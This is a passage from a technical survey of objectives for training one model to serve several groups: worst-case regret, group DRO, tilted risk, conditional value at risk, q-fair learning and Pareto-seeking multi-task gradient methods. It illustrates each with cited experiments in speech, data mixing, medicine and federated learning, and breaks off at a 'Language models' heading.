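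The two objectives sometimes agree. In the census experiment, pooled training is 4.0 percentage points less accurate than the specialist on people with doctorates, while agnostic training is about 2.1 points less accurate than the specialist on each group. Agnostic training does better on both objectives. Narrowing the admissible set can also make the objectives agree. If the document weight must lie between 0.5 and 0.9, the robust language model has a worst-case regret of 0.056, compared with 0.082 for the pooled model, so both objectives select the robust model.

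With a narrow set, regret at each corner must be measured against the best model for that mix. At equal weights, the pooled model has no regret because none of the other three models does better. Its regrets on the two groups still average 0.084, because no single model matches both specialists. Many training methods use that average. It gives the same worst case over the full set but can overstate regret over a smaller one.

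### Weights by another name

Słowik and Bottou ask how robust training differs from ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture of data. They consider a general robust objective that subtracts a constant rᵢ, which acts as a reference loss, from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

max over i of [Lᵢ(θ) − rᵢ].

Equal constants give the worst-group loss. Setting each constant to the lowest loss that any model achieves for that group gives the worst-case regret.

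Their first result concerns robust solutions, meaning parameters that no small change can improve by this measure. If the losses are differentiable at such a solution, the slopes of the binding groups' losses must cancel under some fixed set of weights, because otherwise a small step could reduce all of those losses at once. The solution is therefore a stationary point of ordinary training with those weights.

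The weights can be worked out for the examples above, because a model trained with squared error on a mixture predicts the mixture's average. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, minimizing worst-case loss gave 0.5, the same as ordinary training with all the weight on group 2. Minimizing worst-case regret gave 0.3, the same as weighting the groups equally. In the example with two clients, minimizing worst-case regret gave 0.8, the same as giving the predictable client 60 percent of the weight.

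Conversely, a local minimum of ordinary training on any fixed mixture also solves a robust problem. If each rᵢ is set to group i's loss at that minimum, every difference Lᵢ − rᵢ is zero there. A nearby model that made all the differences negative would lower every group's loss and therefore the weighted loss, which is impossible at a local minimum.

For convex losses, the two results make robust training equivalent to training on a fixed mixture. This equivalence does not hold in general for neural networks, because a stationary point needn't be a minimum and can even be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou think this is unlikely to matter for large networks, and point out that the usual robust training algorithms can't find such solutions anyway.

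Hedging therefore replaces an explicit choice of weights with a choice of reference losses, and training derives the weights from those. In the language experiment, equal reference losses favor the robust model. The specialists' losses, which are 0.32 higher for documents than for conversations, favor the pooled model. The preferred model changes when that difference is 0.21. Someone who wants either result can choose reference losses that produce it, just as they could have chosen weights.

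Słowik and Bottou still prefer to argue about reference losses rather than weights, because setting them all equal or to each group's best result is a natural starting point, while a weight of 0.3 or 0.6 has no obvious meaning on its own. That is a fair argument for stating the reference losses explicitly, but it doesn't establish which ones are right.

### Estimating the best achievable loss

A developer seldom knows the lowest achievable loss for each group. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm estimates it from the training data, but has to train a model to completion in every round. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid this by training one specialist model per group alongside the shared model. Each step estimates the regret by subtracting the specialist's loss on a new example from the shared model's loss on the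 same example. These estimates become more accurate as the specialists improve. For convex losses and m groups, reaching an error of ε takes roughly m log m/ε² examples, close to the minimum number needed for worst-case loss. In theory, then, using regret requires little extra data, though training m additional models can take a lot of computation.

Errors in the estimated reference losses matter only if they differ between groups. Raising every reference loss by 0.1 lowers every regret by 0.1, so the choice of model stays the same. But if only one group's estimate is too high, that group appears better served than it is and gets less weight in training.

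### Speech in different languages

Raw losses can be badly misleading in speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained systems to transcribe several languages using connectionist temporal classification (CTC). This loss is based on the total probability of all the ways to line up a recording with its correct transcript. Longer recordings tend to have higher CTC losses even when the system makes fewer mistakes on them. In one set of languages, group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although it was among the languages the system transcribed best.

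Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript didn't solve the problem, because languages also differ in sound quality and in how hard they are to transcribe. Bartelds and colleagues say that excess loss would be ideal, but that they know of no reliable way to estimate a language's difficulty for this purpose without much more computation.

They instead gave each batch of recordings about the same total duration, which makes the losses easier to compare. They also changed the weight update to divide a group's loss by its current weight plus a constant α, so a group that already has a lot of weight gains more slowly. If two languages had constant losses of 3 and 1, group DRO would move nearly all the weight to the first. With α = 0.1, the new rule settles at weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

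The main tests used five sets of six languages, two pretrained models and one hour of speech per language. Further tests used more data for two of the sets, making 14 comparisons in total. The measure is the character error rate, which can exceed 100 percent because extra characters count as errors. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven of the 14 comparisons and the average error rate in all of them. In one case, the error rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9 to 105.4 percent.

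CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate every time. The largest relative reduction was 47.1 percent, from 97.2 to 51.4 percent for Cantonese, and the smallest was from 33.2 to 32.2 percent for Khmer. The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favors CTC-DRO, because Bartelds and colleagues chose the version of each robust model that did best on the worst language in development data, but chose the ordinary model by its loss. Group DRO had the same advantage and still did badly, which strengthens the evidence against using raw losses here.

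### Excess loss as a recipe for training data

Excess loss has had more influence on how developers mix training text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use it to choose how much of each source a language model should see:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO on the excess loss, which is its loss minus the reference model's, counting negative values as zero.
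3. Average the source weights over the course of that training.
4. Train the large model on text mixed in those proportions.

They tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to set the mixture for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the share of scientific papers from one large archive fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The large model's perplexity improved on all 22 sources, including those given less weight. Its average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Setting the mixture took 8 percent of the computation needed to train the large model.

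Using only the second model's raw loss, which favors the hardest sources, did not produce the same gains, and neither did favoring the sources easiest for the reference model. Nearly random text has a high loss under any model, so a model learns little from more of it.

DoReMi measures excess loss against one ordinary small model rather than the best model for each source, so it isn't quite regret. The reference model is trained on the default mixture and may do much worse than it could on a source it rarely saw. Xie and colleagues found that the choice of reference model affects the weights, and that using small models with a billion parameters shifted weight to a different collection of web text. The improvement on every source also means that the default mixture was inefficient, and it provides little evidence about how to settle a real conflict between groups.

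Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from DoReMi in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, which trained billion-parameter models on 17 of the Pile's sources. Average accuracy on 13 tasks was 45.75 percent with weights set by people, 47.94 percent with DoReMi, 48.22 percent with RegMix (which predicts good mixtures from many small training runs), and 48.50 percent with their own method. A baseline that appears to have used only the Pile's general web text reached 47.83 percent, so much of DoReMi's benefit may have come from favoring that source. DoReMi's weights also swung widely during training. When the target was computer code and company emails, however, DoReMi (38.18 percent) did far better than RegMix (33.15 percent) and nearly as well as the new method (38.35 percent).

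DoReMi fixes the mixture before the main training run. *DataFlex* (2026) describes several successors that adjust it during training. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the mixture during training, for language models trained on people's preferences between answers, and its references are closer to those in the definition of regret. The method first trains a specialist for each task, such as coding or avoiding harmful answers, and then trains one shared model to minimize the largest average shortfall from the specialists. An example stops contributing once the shared model matches the specialist on it. Average performance rose by up to 9.42 percent over ordinary training on the combined data, but the method requires training all the specialists first.

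### Patients with fewer tests

Groups can also differ in how much information a model has about them. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. If two groups come from the same population and one has had all the other's tests and more, its lowest achievable loss can't be higher than the other's, because a model can ignore the extra tests. A high loss may therefore mean only that a group's tests reveal little.

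Their method minimizes the worst-group excess loss. To estimate each group's best achievable loss, it trains several kinds of model on part of the group's data and measures the best one's loss on held-out patients. It then lowers the estimate, by a larger margin for smaller groups, to avoid overlooking a group that could still improve.

One test on national health survey data was designed so that the groups' best losses differed more than usual. The new method had a worst-group loss of 0.590, while three rival methods for patients who have had different tests scored between 0.622 and 0.696. With the survey's original groups, whose best losses were closer together, group DRO using only the information available for everyone scored 0.523, better than the new method's 0.548. The new method also changes how groups share information, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using excess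 loss.

The estimates were least reliable for small groups. In one test on heart patients from four hospitals, the method had a higher worst-group excess loss than every competing method. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the safety margin had cut its reference loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so the model appeared to serve those patients much worse than it probably did. Konti and colleagues conclude that excess loss helps when groups' best losses differ and the estimates are reliable.

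### Does a poor best result weaken a group's claim?

Regret gives a group less priority when its best achievable result is poor. That seems right for the coin-toss client. Nobody can predict a coin toss, and on almost any view, slightly reducing that client's loss doesn't justify making the predictable client worse off.

Worst-case regret is harder to defend when people could change the best achievable result. Konti and colleagues estimated best losses of 0.323 and 0.251 for two of the groups in their designed test. If a model gives both groups a loss of 0.5, their excess losses are 0.177 and 0.249, so regret gives priority to the patients with more informative tests. If the other patients have less informative tests because their clinic can't afford better ones, they also get lower priority in training. A hospital that watched only excess loss could bring it to zero for these patients and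 see no reason to order more tests.

Past neglect can have the same effect. Słowik and Bottou describe people with minority accents who give up on voice assistants that misunderstand them, which leaves developers with even less of their speech. A specialist trained on so little data will do badly, and its high loss will make the shared model look adequate by comparison. Documents in the language experiment may be a mild example, since their specialist had less than half as many training words as the one for conversations. If more text lowered the document specialist's perplexity from 84 to below about 75, the robust model, rather than the pooled one, would have the lower worst-case regret.

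Słowik and Bottou recommend first finding the best achievable result for each group and checking whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, robust training can't help, because no shared model will beat that result. The developer should instead look for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model. Słowik and Bottou suggest training one model to come close to every group's best result only when all of those results are acceptable.

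This order of work answers much of the objection, because regret then determines only how to share out the losses that the choice of model can affect. Someone must still decide what is acceptable. Even when a group's best achievable result is acceptable, a shared model can fall far enough short of it to be unacceptable. Capping each group's raw loss, alongside the regret objective, would guard against that.

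## Objectives between the average and the worst group

Minimizing the average loss can leave one group with a high loss, while minimizing the worst-group loss can make many people worse off to spare a few. A tempered objective lies between the two. It starts from an average defined by a reference weighting, μ₁, μ₂, …, μₚ, and a parameter sets how far it leans toward the worst group. Three common tempered objectives are worst-case losses over a smaller or penalized set of weightings, so choosing the parameter means deciding which weightings to take seriously.

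### Blending the two extremes

The simplest option is to add the average and the worst-group loss together in fixed proportions. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose this for language models trained on people's preferences:

(1 − χ)(μ₁L₁ + … + μₚLₚ) + χ max(L₁, …, Lₚ).

At χ = 0 this is the average loss, and at χ = 1 it is the worst-group loss. For values in between, Ramesh and colleagues show that it equals the highest weighted sum of group losses over all weightings that mix 1 − χ parts of the reference weighting with χ parts of any weighting. Each group therefore keeps at least 1 − χ of its reference weight. With two groups, equal reference weights and χ = 0.4, each group's weight can range from 0.3 to 0.7.

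### Averaging over the worst-served fraction

Another objective averages the loss over only the worst-served fraction α of the population. With ten equally weighted groups and α = 0.2, that means the two groups with the highest losses. People in finance call this measure conditional value at risk, and some researchers call it the superquantile.

*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) applies the superquantile across clients and shows that it is a worst-case loss with a cap on each client's weight. The cap is μᵢ/α for a client with reference weight μᵢ, or 1/(αn) when n clients are weighted equally. The worst-case weighting gives the group with the highest loss as much weight as its cap allows, then the group with the next highest loss, until the weights add up to one. At α = 1, the caps allow only the reference weighting.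 When α is no larger than the smallest reference weight, the caps no longer bind and the objective is the worst-group loss.

In training, it helps to write the same quantity with a threshold η, as *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2020) does:

η + (1/α)[μ₁ max(0, L₁ − η) + … + μₚ max(0, Lₚ − η)],

minimized over η. Groups with losses below the threshold have no influence. In each round of Pillutla and colleagues' algorithm, the server estimates the threshold from a random sample of clients and averages only the updates from clients above it. A small sample distorts the objective. With 50 clients per round and α = 0.5, the error could be as large as a fifth of the highest possible loss, though Pillutla and colleagues got useful results at about these settings and consider the bound pessimistic.

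The difference between a floor and a cap matters most when there are many groups. With 1,000 equally weighted clients, a blend with χ = 0.05 gives 5 percent of the weight to the worst client, which may just have corrupted data. Conditional value at risk with α = 0.05 spreads all the weight over the 50 worst, at 2 percent each. It also limits how much estimation error hedging can add, since skewness can't exceed 1/α when the reference weights match the groups' shares of the data. But it gives no weight to the other 950 clients, so it can't distinguish between two models that differ only in their losses on those clients.

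### Charging for distance from the reference

Tilted risk keeps every weighting open but makes the unusual ones expensive. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, brought it into general use in machine learning from statistics and information theory. For groups, the formula is

(1/t) log(μ₁e^(tL₁) + … + μₚe^(tLₚ)),

where t is the tilt. It approaches the average loss as t falls to zero and the worst-group loss as t grows. For small t, it is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses between groups. Unlike a direct penalty on variance, though, it never improves when a group's loss goes up, so it gives no reason to level down.

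For positive t, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent form:

max over λ of [λ₁L₁ + … + λₚLₚ − (1/t)(λ₁ log(λ₁/μ₁) + … + λₚ log(λₚ/μₚ))].

The sum of logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when λ equals the reference weighting. The least favorable weighting gives each group a weight proportional to μᵢe^(tLᵢ).

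The pooled language model has log losses of 4.575 on documents and 4.135 on conversations. With equal reference weights and t = 1, the least favorable weight on documents is 0.608, which gives a weighted loss of 4.402. The penalty for moving that far from 0.5 is 0.024, so the tilted risk is 4.379. The tilted risk is also the logarithm of the model's average perplexity, so averaging raw perplexities instead of log losses amounts to tilting with t = 1.

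Putting all the weight on group i incurs a penalty of log(1/μᵢ)/t, so a small group's loss has to be much higher than the others' before that group dominates the objective. For certain convex losses, Li and colleagues prove that raising t never raises the trained model's highest loss and never lowers its average loss.

### Where the choice between the models changes

The language experiment by Mohri and colleagues shows how these parameters compare. The pooled model has the lower average loss and the robust model has the lower worst-case loss, so under every tempered objective, the model that scores better changes at some setting. The table gives the settings at which the robust model scores better, for two reference weightings. It also includes the power rule, which the next part explains.

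| Objective | Equal reference weights | Reference weight of 0.20 on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | χ above 0.32 | χ above 0.58 |
| Conditional value at risk | α below 0.76 | α below 0.30 |
| Tilted risk | t above 2.55 | t above 8.07 |
| Power rule | q above 11.2 | q above 35.5 |

The blend and conditional value at risk switch between the two models when the highest weight they allow on documents reaches 0.66, where the models tie. Tilted risk has no such single weight, because its least favorable document weight depends on the model's losses. At t = 2.55, that weight is 0.75 for the pooled model and 0.56 for the robust one, whose two losses are closer together.

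The reference weighting can matter as much as the parameter χ, so the value of χ alone doesn't fully describe the objective. In the census experiment, the agnostic model beats the pooled one only if people with doctorates get more than about 51 percent of the weight. If the two groups start with equal weights, a blend with χ = 0.03 is enough to select the agnostic model. If people with doctorates start at their 1.3 percent share of the data, χ has to exceed 0.51.

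The scale of the losses matters too. If log losses use base 2 instead of base e, tilted risk switches models at a tilt of 1.77 rather than 2.55, even though the models are the same. Tempering also leaves open the choice between loss and regret. The pooled model's larger group regret is below the robust model's larger one, and its smaller group regret is below the robust model's smaller one. With equal reference weights, the pooled model therefore wins at every setting of every objective in the table when regret is used.

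### Powers of loss and reward

The power rule comes from engineers who share network capacity among users. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted it to train one model for many devices. Their method, q-fair federated learning, minimizes

(μ₁L₁^(q+1) + … + μₚLₚ^(q+1))/(q + 1).

At q = 0 the objective is the average loss, and a large enough q gives the worst-group loss. A group's weight in training is proportional to μᵢLᵢ^q, so at q = 5, a group with twice another's loss counts 32 times as much if their μᵢ are equal. In the language experiment, the pooled model's group losses differ by only about 11 percent, so only a high q changes the choice.

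The power objective depends on the ratios between losses, while tilting depends on their differences. Changing the unit of loss therefore doesn't change which model minimizes the power objective, but adding a constant to every loss can. The power objective also doesn't exactly fit the pattern of hedging over weightings. Its (q + 1)th root is the highest weighted sum of the losses over a set of weightings, but every weighting in that set except the reference one adds up to less than one.

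Economists apply powers to welfare instead of loss. An isoelastic welfare function sums u^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) over people or groups, where u is the reward each receives and γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 it is the sum of rewards. At γ = 1 the formula becomes a sum of logarithms, which ranks options by the product of rewards, known as Nash welfare. An extra unit of reward counts 2^γ times as much for somebody who has half as much, so as γ grows, the ranking depends increasingly on the worst-off group.

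*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options have the same total, so a sum can't choose between them. Nash welfare and any positive γ both select B. Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should learn each party's rewards separately and then choose a welfare function openly, rather than pool everyone's judgments. They take the parties' weights as given.

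Researchers have continued to use this family with language models. *GTAlign* (2025) trains an assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, so it doesn't test how to settle conflicts between groups of users. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies when a generative AI tool should ask a user for more information, and uses γ to set the balance between equity and efficiency. A practical difficulty is that Nash welfare is zero whenever anybody's reward is zero, and many reward scores have no natural zero.

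### What the experiments found

The main experiments are several years old and used small models, so they are better evidence about the objectives than about current systems. Li and colleagues compared q-fair learning with ordinary federated training on four datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on new examples before and after switching to the q-fair objective.

| Data | q | Average | Worst tenth of devices | Best tenth of devices |
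|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The vehicle result is striking, but with only 23 sensors, the worst tenth is just two or three of them. The gain on Shakespeare is no larger than the variation between runs. Where the average didn't fall, ordinary training had left room to help the worst devices without lowering it, so the result can't show how much average accuracy people should give up when helping those devices does lower it.

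Tilted risk did almost exactly as well as the q-fair method on the vehicle data. In the 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, a tilt of 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth of sensors from 42.1 to 70.7 percent and left average accuracy at 85.3 percent. The q-fair method reached 70.4 percent on the worst tenth. The choice between the two formulas seems to have mattered much less than using either one.

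Tempered objectives sometimes achieve even higher accuracy on the worst group than worst-case training does. Li and colleagues measured the following accuracies, in percent, on the census data. The q-fair row uses the smaller of two values of q.

| Training | Doctorate holders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.9 | 83.3 |
| Agnostic (worst-case) | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| q-fair | 74.1 | 82.7 |

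The lead over agnostic training on doctorate holders is within that method's spread of 2.2 points. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a starting model to adapt quickly to 5,000 curve-fitting tasks. Average error on the worst tenth of new tasks was 5.16 with ordinary training, 4.85 with a worst-case method and 4.29 with a tilt of 2. Since a large enough q or t gives the worst-case objective, any real advantage of a smaller value must come from easier optimization or better performance on new data. Li and colleagues also found that q-fair training needed fewer rounds of communication than agnostic training to reach similar performance. They speculate that the worst-group loss is slower to minimize because it has sharp corners where the worst group changes. Even someone who wants strict priority for the worst group may therefore get better results by training with a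 moderate q or t.

Tempering reduces the added errors among everyone else but doesn't eliminate them. Per 10,000 people in the census data, q-fair training would avoid about five errors among doctorate holders and add about 59 among the rest.

Wrong labels are a further danger, because a mislabeled example has a high loss and so gets more weight. Li and colleagues tested this on a dataset about HIV with 20 common examples for each rare one, after reshuffling 30 percent of the labels. Ordinary training got 24.0 percent of the rare class right, and a robust objective that hedged over individual examples got only 5.1 percent. Accuracy on the rare class rose to 77.8 percent with an objective that combined a positive tilt between classes, which gives more weight to the class with the higher loss, and a negative tilt within each class, which gives less weight to the examples with the highest losses.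 Overall accuracy also rose, from 83.1 percent with ordinary training to 90.0 percent.

### How to choose the parameter

A tempering parameter can be used either to express doubt about the weights or to give priority to people who are worse off. Only doubt is a reason to temper less as the developer learns more about who will use the model.

Researchers usually choose the tilt by trying several values and comparing them on validation data. In their federated and curve-fitting experiments, Li and colleagues tried tilts from 0.1 to 200 and kept the one with the fairest results that didn't worsen average performance. This rule rejects any tilt that worsens the average, however much it improves fairness. They couldn't apply it when they compressed credit records for people with more and less education, using each group's excess error over its own best compression as the loss. A tilt of 200 made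 the two groups' losses nearly equal, a tilt of 10 narrowed the gap less, and no value was best for both groups. They reported several values, which leaves the choice to the reader.

Súkeník and Lampert point out that trying many values also weakens guarantees based on a validation set, because developers compare more models on it. Their own bounds, which rely on the training data, hold for any number of tempered objectives at once. A developer can therefore train many models without weakening the bounds, but still needs a reason to pick one. Pillutla and colleagues let each user pick the model that works best on their own data. This avoids much of the conflict if the developer can run several models, but it doesn't help when everyone has to share one.

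A more direct approach is to ask people what they would trade. Suppose documents have a log loss 0.5 higher than conversations, and people would accept up to 3 units of extra loss on conversations to save 1 unit on documents. With equal reference weights, this trade implies weights of 0.75 on documents and 0.25 on conversations, which correspond to a tilt of (log 3)/0.5 ≈ 2.2 or a blend with χ = 0.5. Asking again about a smaller gap helps to choose between the two, because the acceptable trade shrinks toward 1 to 1 under the tilt but stays at 3 to 1 under the blend. This approach assumes that losses are comparable between groups and that people's answers are stable. People also need to say whether they care about unequal prospects or unequal results. *When to Ask a Question* measures welfare from realized outcomes, so a fair coin toss that leaves one person with everything still counts as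 unequal.

When the decision belongs to the public, limits on the weights are probably easier to debate than a tilt of 2.2. A citizens' panel could set a minimum share for every group, which defines a blend, or a maximum, which defines a cap. But the panel's answer may not fit either form. Suppose it wants documents to count for between 10 and 30 percent. A blend built around 20 percent with a minimum of 10 lets their weight rise to 60 percent, and a cap of 30 percent lets it fall to zero. In such cases, the developer should train on the agreed range directly.

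## Weighted sums and Pareto-seeking gradient methods

Some training methods look for any Pareto-optimal model, without using a stated weighting or a worst case. They come from research on multi-task learning, in which one neural network learns several tasks at once. A driving system, for example, might label the objects in a camera image and also estimate how far away they are. The tasks share most of the network, and each adds a small part of its own. Each task has its own loss, just as each group does when one model serves several groups, so the mathematics is the same.

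The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of the task losses. If every weight is positive, the model with the lowest sum is Pareto-optimal, because any model that was at least as good on every task and better on one would have a lower sum. When the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal model also minimizes some weighted sum. This is not true in general for neural networks, so weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal models, as they missed option C in the earlier example.

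Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, illustrate this with two artificial losses. Along the line between their lowest points, the losses depend on a single number t:

L₁ = 1 − e^(−(t − 1)²) and L₂ = 1 − e^(−(t + 1)²).

The first loss is lowest at t = 1 and the second at t = −1, and every value in between is Pareto-optimal. Both losses are 0.632 at t = 0, but at t = 1 they are 0 and 0.982, which average 0.491, so equal weights favor the ends over the middle. The best values of t under equal weights are about −0.96 and 0.96, and unequal weights move the best value even closer to one end. When Lin and colleagues trained with weighted sums 100 times, they got only extreme solutions. Ten runs of multiple-gradient descent all ended near the middle.

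### Multiple-gradient descent

A loss's gradient lists its slope with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Two tasks conflict when a step against one task's gradient raises the other task's loss. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published an algorithm in 2012 that looks for a step that helps every task, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to large neural networks. In each round, it:

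1. computes each task's gradient, g₁, g₂ and so on;
2. finds the non-negative weights α₁, α₂, …, summing to one, that make the vector d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … as short as possible;
3. moves the shared parameters a small distance against d, or stops if d is zero.

This works because every task's gradient has an inner product with d at least as large as d's squared length. If one gradient had a smaller inner product, shifting some weight toward it would make d shorter. A small enough step against d therefore lowers every loss.

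With two tasks, the weight on the first is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose a network has two shared parameters and the gradients are g₁ = (5, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. The formula gives α = 6/36 = 1/6, and d = (5, 1)/6 + 5(−1, 1)/6 = (0, 1). With a step size of 0.01, both losses fall by about 0.01. A step against the plain average of the gradients, (2, 1), would lower the first loss by 0.11 but raise the second by 0.01.

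For each pair of conflicting gradients, PCGrad, a later method, subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other, then combines the results. In the example, g₁ becomes (3, 3) and g₂ becomes about (−0.23, 1.15). The table compares the approximate effects of one step, using the average of the corrected gradients for PCGrad. The last row shows multiple-gradient descent run with the first loss divided by 5, as if it were measured in larger units, and the result converted back to the original units.

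| Update | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | −0.110 | +0.010 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| PCGrad | −0.090 | −0.007 |
| Multiple-gradient descent, loss 1 rescaled | −0.016 | −0.003 |

The last three updates all help both tasks, but they divide the improvement very differently.

### Where the algorithm stops

A model is Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, so no direction lowers every loss to first order. Multiple-gradient descent stops at such points. Sener and Koltun note that every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but the reverse may not be true. For instance, a model at which one task's gradient is zero is Pareto-stationary even if that task's loss is at a peak, because all the weight can go on that task. Even at a local minimum, very different parameters might lower every task's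 loss. If the losses are convex and every task has positive weight, Pareto stationarity guarantees Pareto optimality.

Researchers who train language models on several objectives don't always distinguish Pareto stationarity from Pareto optimality. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its method converges to a Pareto-stationary point, and describes this as ensuring that no objective can improve without another getting worse. The proof only rules out such improvement by small steps. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses a similar update, claims only that each step improves every objective unless the model is already Pareto-stationary.

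Lin and colleagues wanted to let developers choose among Pareto-optimal models. Their method divides the possible combinations of losses into regions, each representing a different balance between the tasks. For each region, it first moves the model toward that region and then looks for steps that lower every loss without leaving it. In a test on locating a car from camera images, one setting gave errors of 7.3 meters in position and 2.3 degrees in direction, and another gave 8.4 meters and 1.8 degrees. The first had a lower position error than any of the three weighted sums tested, and the second had a lower direction error than any of them, but three weightings are too few for a strong comparison.

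### Do the special methods beat a weighted sum?

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on the reported advantages of such methods. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared several of them with a plain sum of the losses, whose weights were not tuned. They added standard protections against overfitting and tested every method on overlapping digits, celebrity portraits, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. None consistently did better than the sum. On the portraits, which involve 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent each took more than a week.

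Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods help mainly by preventing overfitting. Multiple-gradient descent can stop at many points where gradient descent on the plain sum would continue, which has much the same effect as stopping training early. When they removed the other protections against overfitting, the special methods overfit later than the plain sum.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, did tune the weights. They trained 54 small networks to translate English into French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine language mixes and six learning rates. Every multi-task optimization method ended up on the trade-off curve that these models traced. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed, so they behaved much like fixed weights. When the languages were French, with about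 41 million examples, and Romanian, with only 610,320, a mix of roughly 30 to 70 beat the multi-task methods on both.

Xin and colleagues also found reasons to distrust earlier comparisons. Published error rates for multiple-gradient descent on the celebrity portraits range from 8.25 to 10.82 percent. In their own tests, the weighted sum had an error of 9.23 percent, PCGrad 9.35 and multiple-gradient descent 9.53. Results varied six to seven times as much across a few learning rates as across random seeds, so a poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look better than it is. The extra computation might also be better used on a larger network. A translation network with four times as many layers trained slightly faster than the original did with multiple-gradient descent, and improved the whole trade-off curve.

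In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved a less favorable result about weighted sums. They studied networks with two linear layers, the first shared by all tasks. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once. With fewer units, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and weighted sums can miss balanced models where those surfaces meet.

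For a single shared unit, they show that, under some technical assumptions, weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal model if and only if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no pair is negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition. Three tasks fail it if every pair is negatively correlated, because reversing one task's sign leaves the other two negatively correlated. If the ideal predictions were random, the chance of meeting the condition would shrink very quickly as the number of tasks grew.

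Hu and colleagues tested this on three tasks that fail the condition, taken from a robotics dataset. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the resulting models clustered around solutions that did well on one or two tasks at the expense of the rest. Multiple-gradient descent found a balanced model that none of those weightings produced.

These findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues say they don't dispute the experiments by Xin and colleagues, only the use of a theorem about convex losses to explain them. Their own proof covers linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks, and it assumes all tasks use the same inputs. Xin and colleagues plotted trade-off curves for two tasks, and the linear theory predicts that weighted sums don't fail with two tasks. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the networks Xin and colleagues used weren't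 linear, but a sweep over three or more strongly conflicting tasks would be a harder test of weighted sums.

### Finding the weights

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) helps explain why the experiments seemed to disagree. Gama and Grassi began with 16 methods and tested the most promising ones on harder problems. The table shows the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

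| Data | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping digits | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Equal weights did much worse on these problems, although they had matched the special methods on two similar tasks. The gap was largest on the molecules, where the tasks' gradients agreed least. Well-chosen fixed weights closed nearly all of it, but Gama and Grassi got those weights by running a special method and recording the weights it settled on. They also found fixed weights less stable, with one set for the molecules giving results from about −50 to −95 percent.

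The practical problem is therefore finding good weights with little compute, which *AutoScale* (2025) calls a major open challenge for weighted sums. Xin and colleagues could try nine mixes of two languages, but trying three weights for each of 11 properties would take 177,147 runs. A Pareto-seeking method may be worth using to search for a good model even if a weighted sum could have produced the same one.

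### Language models

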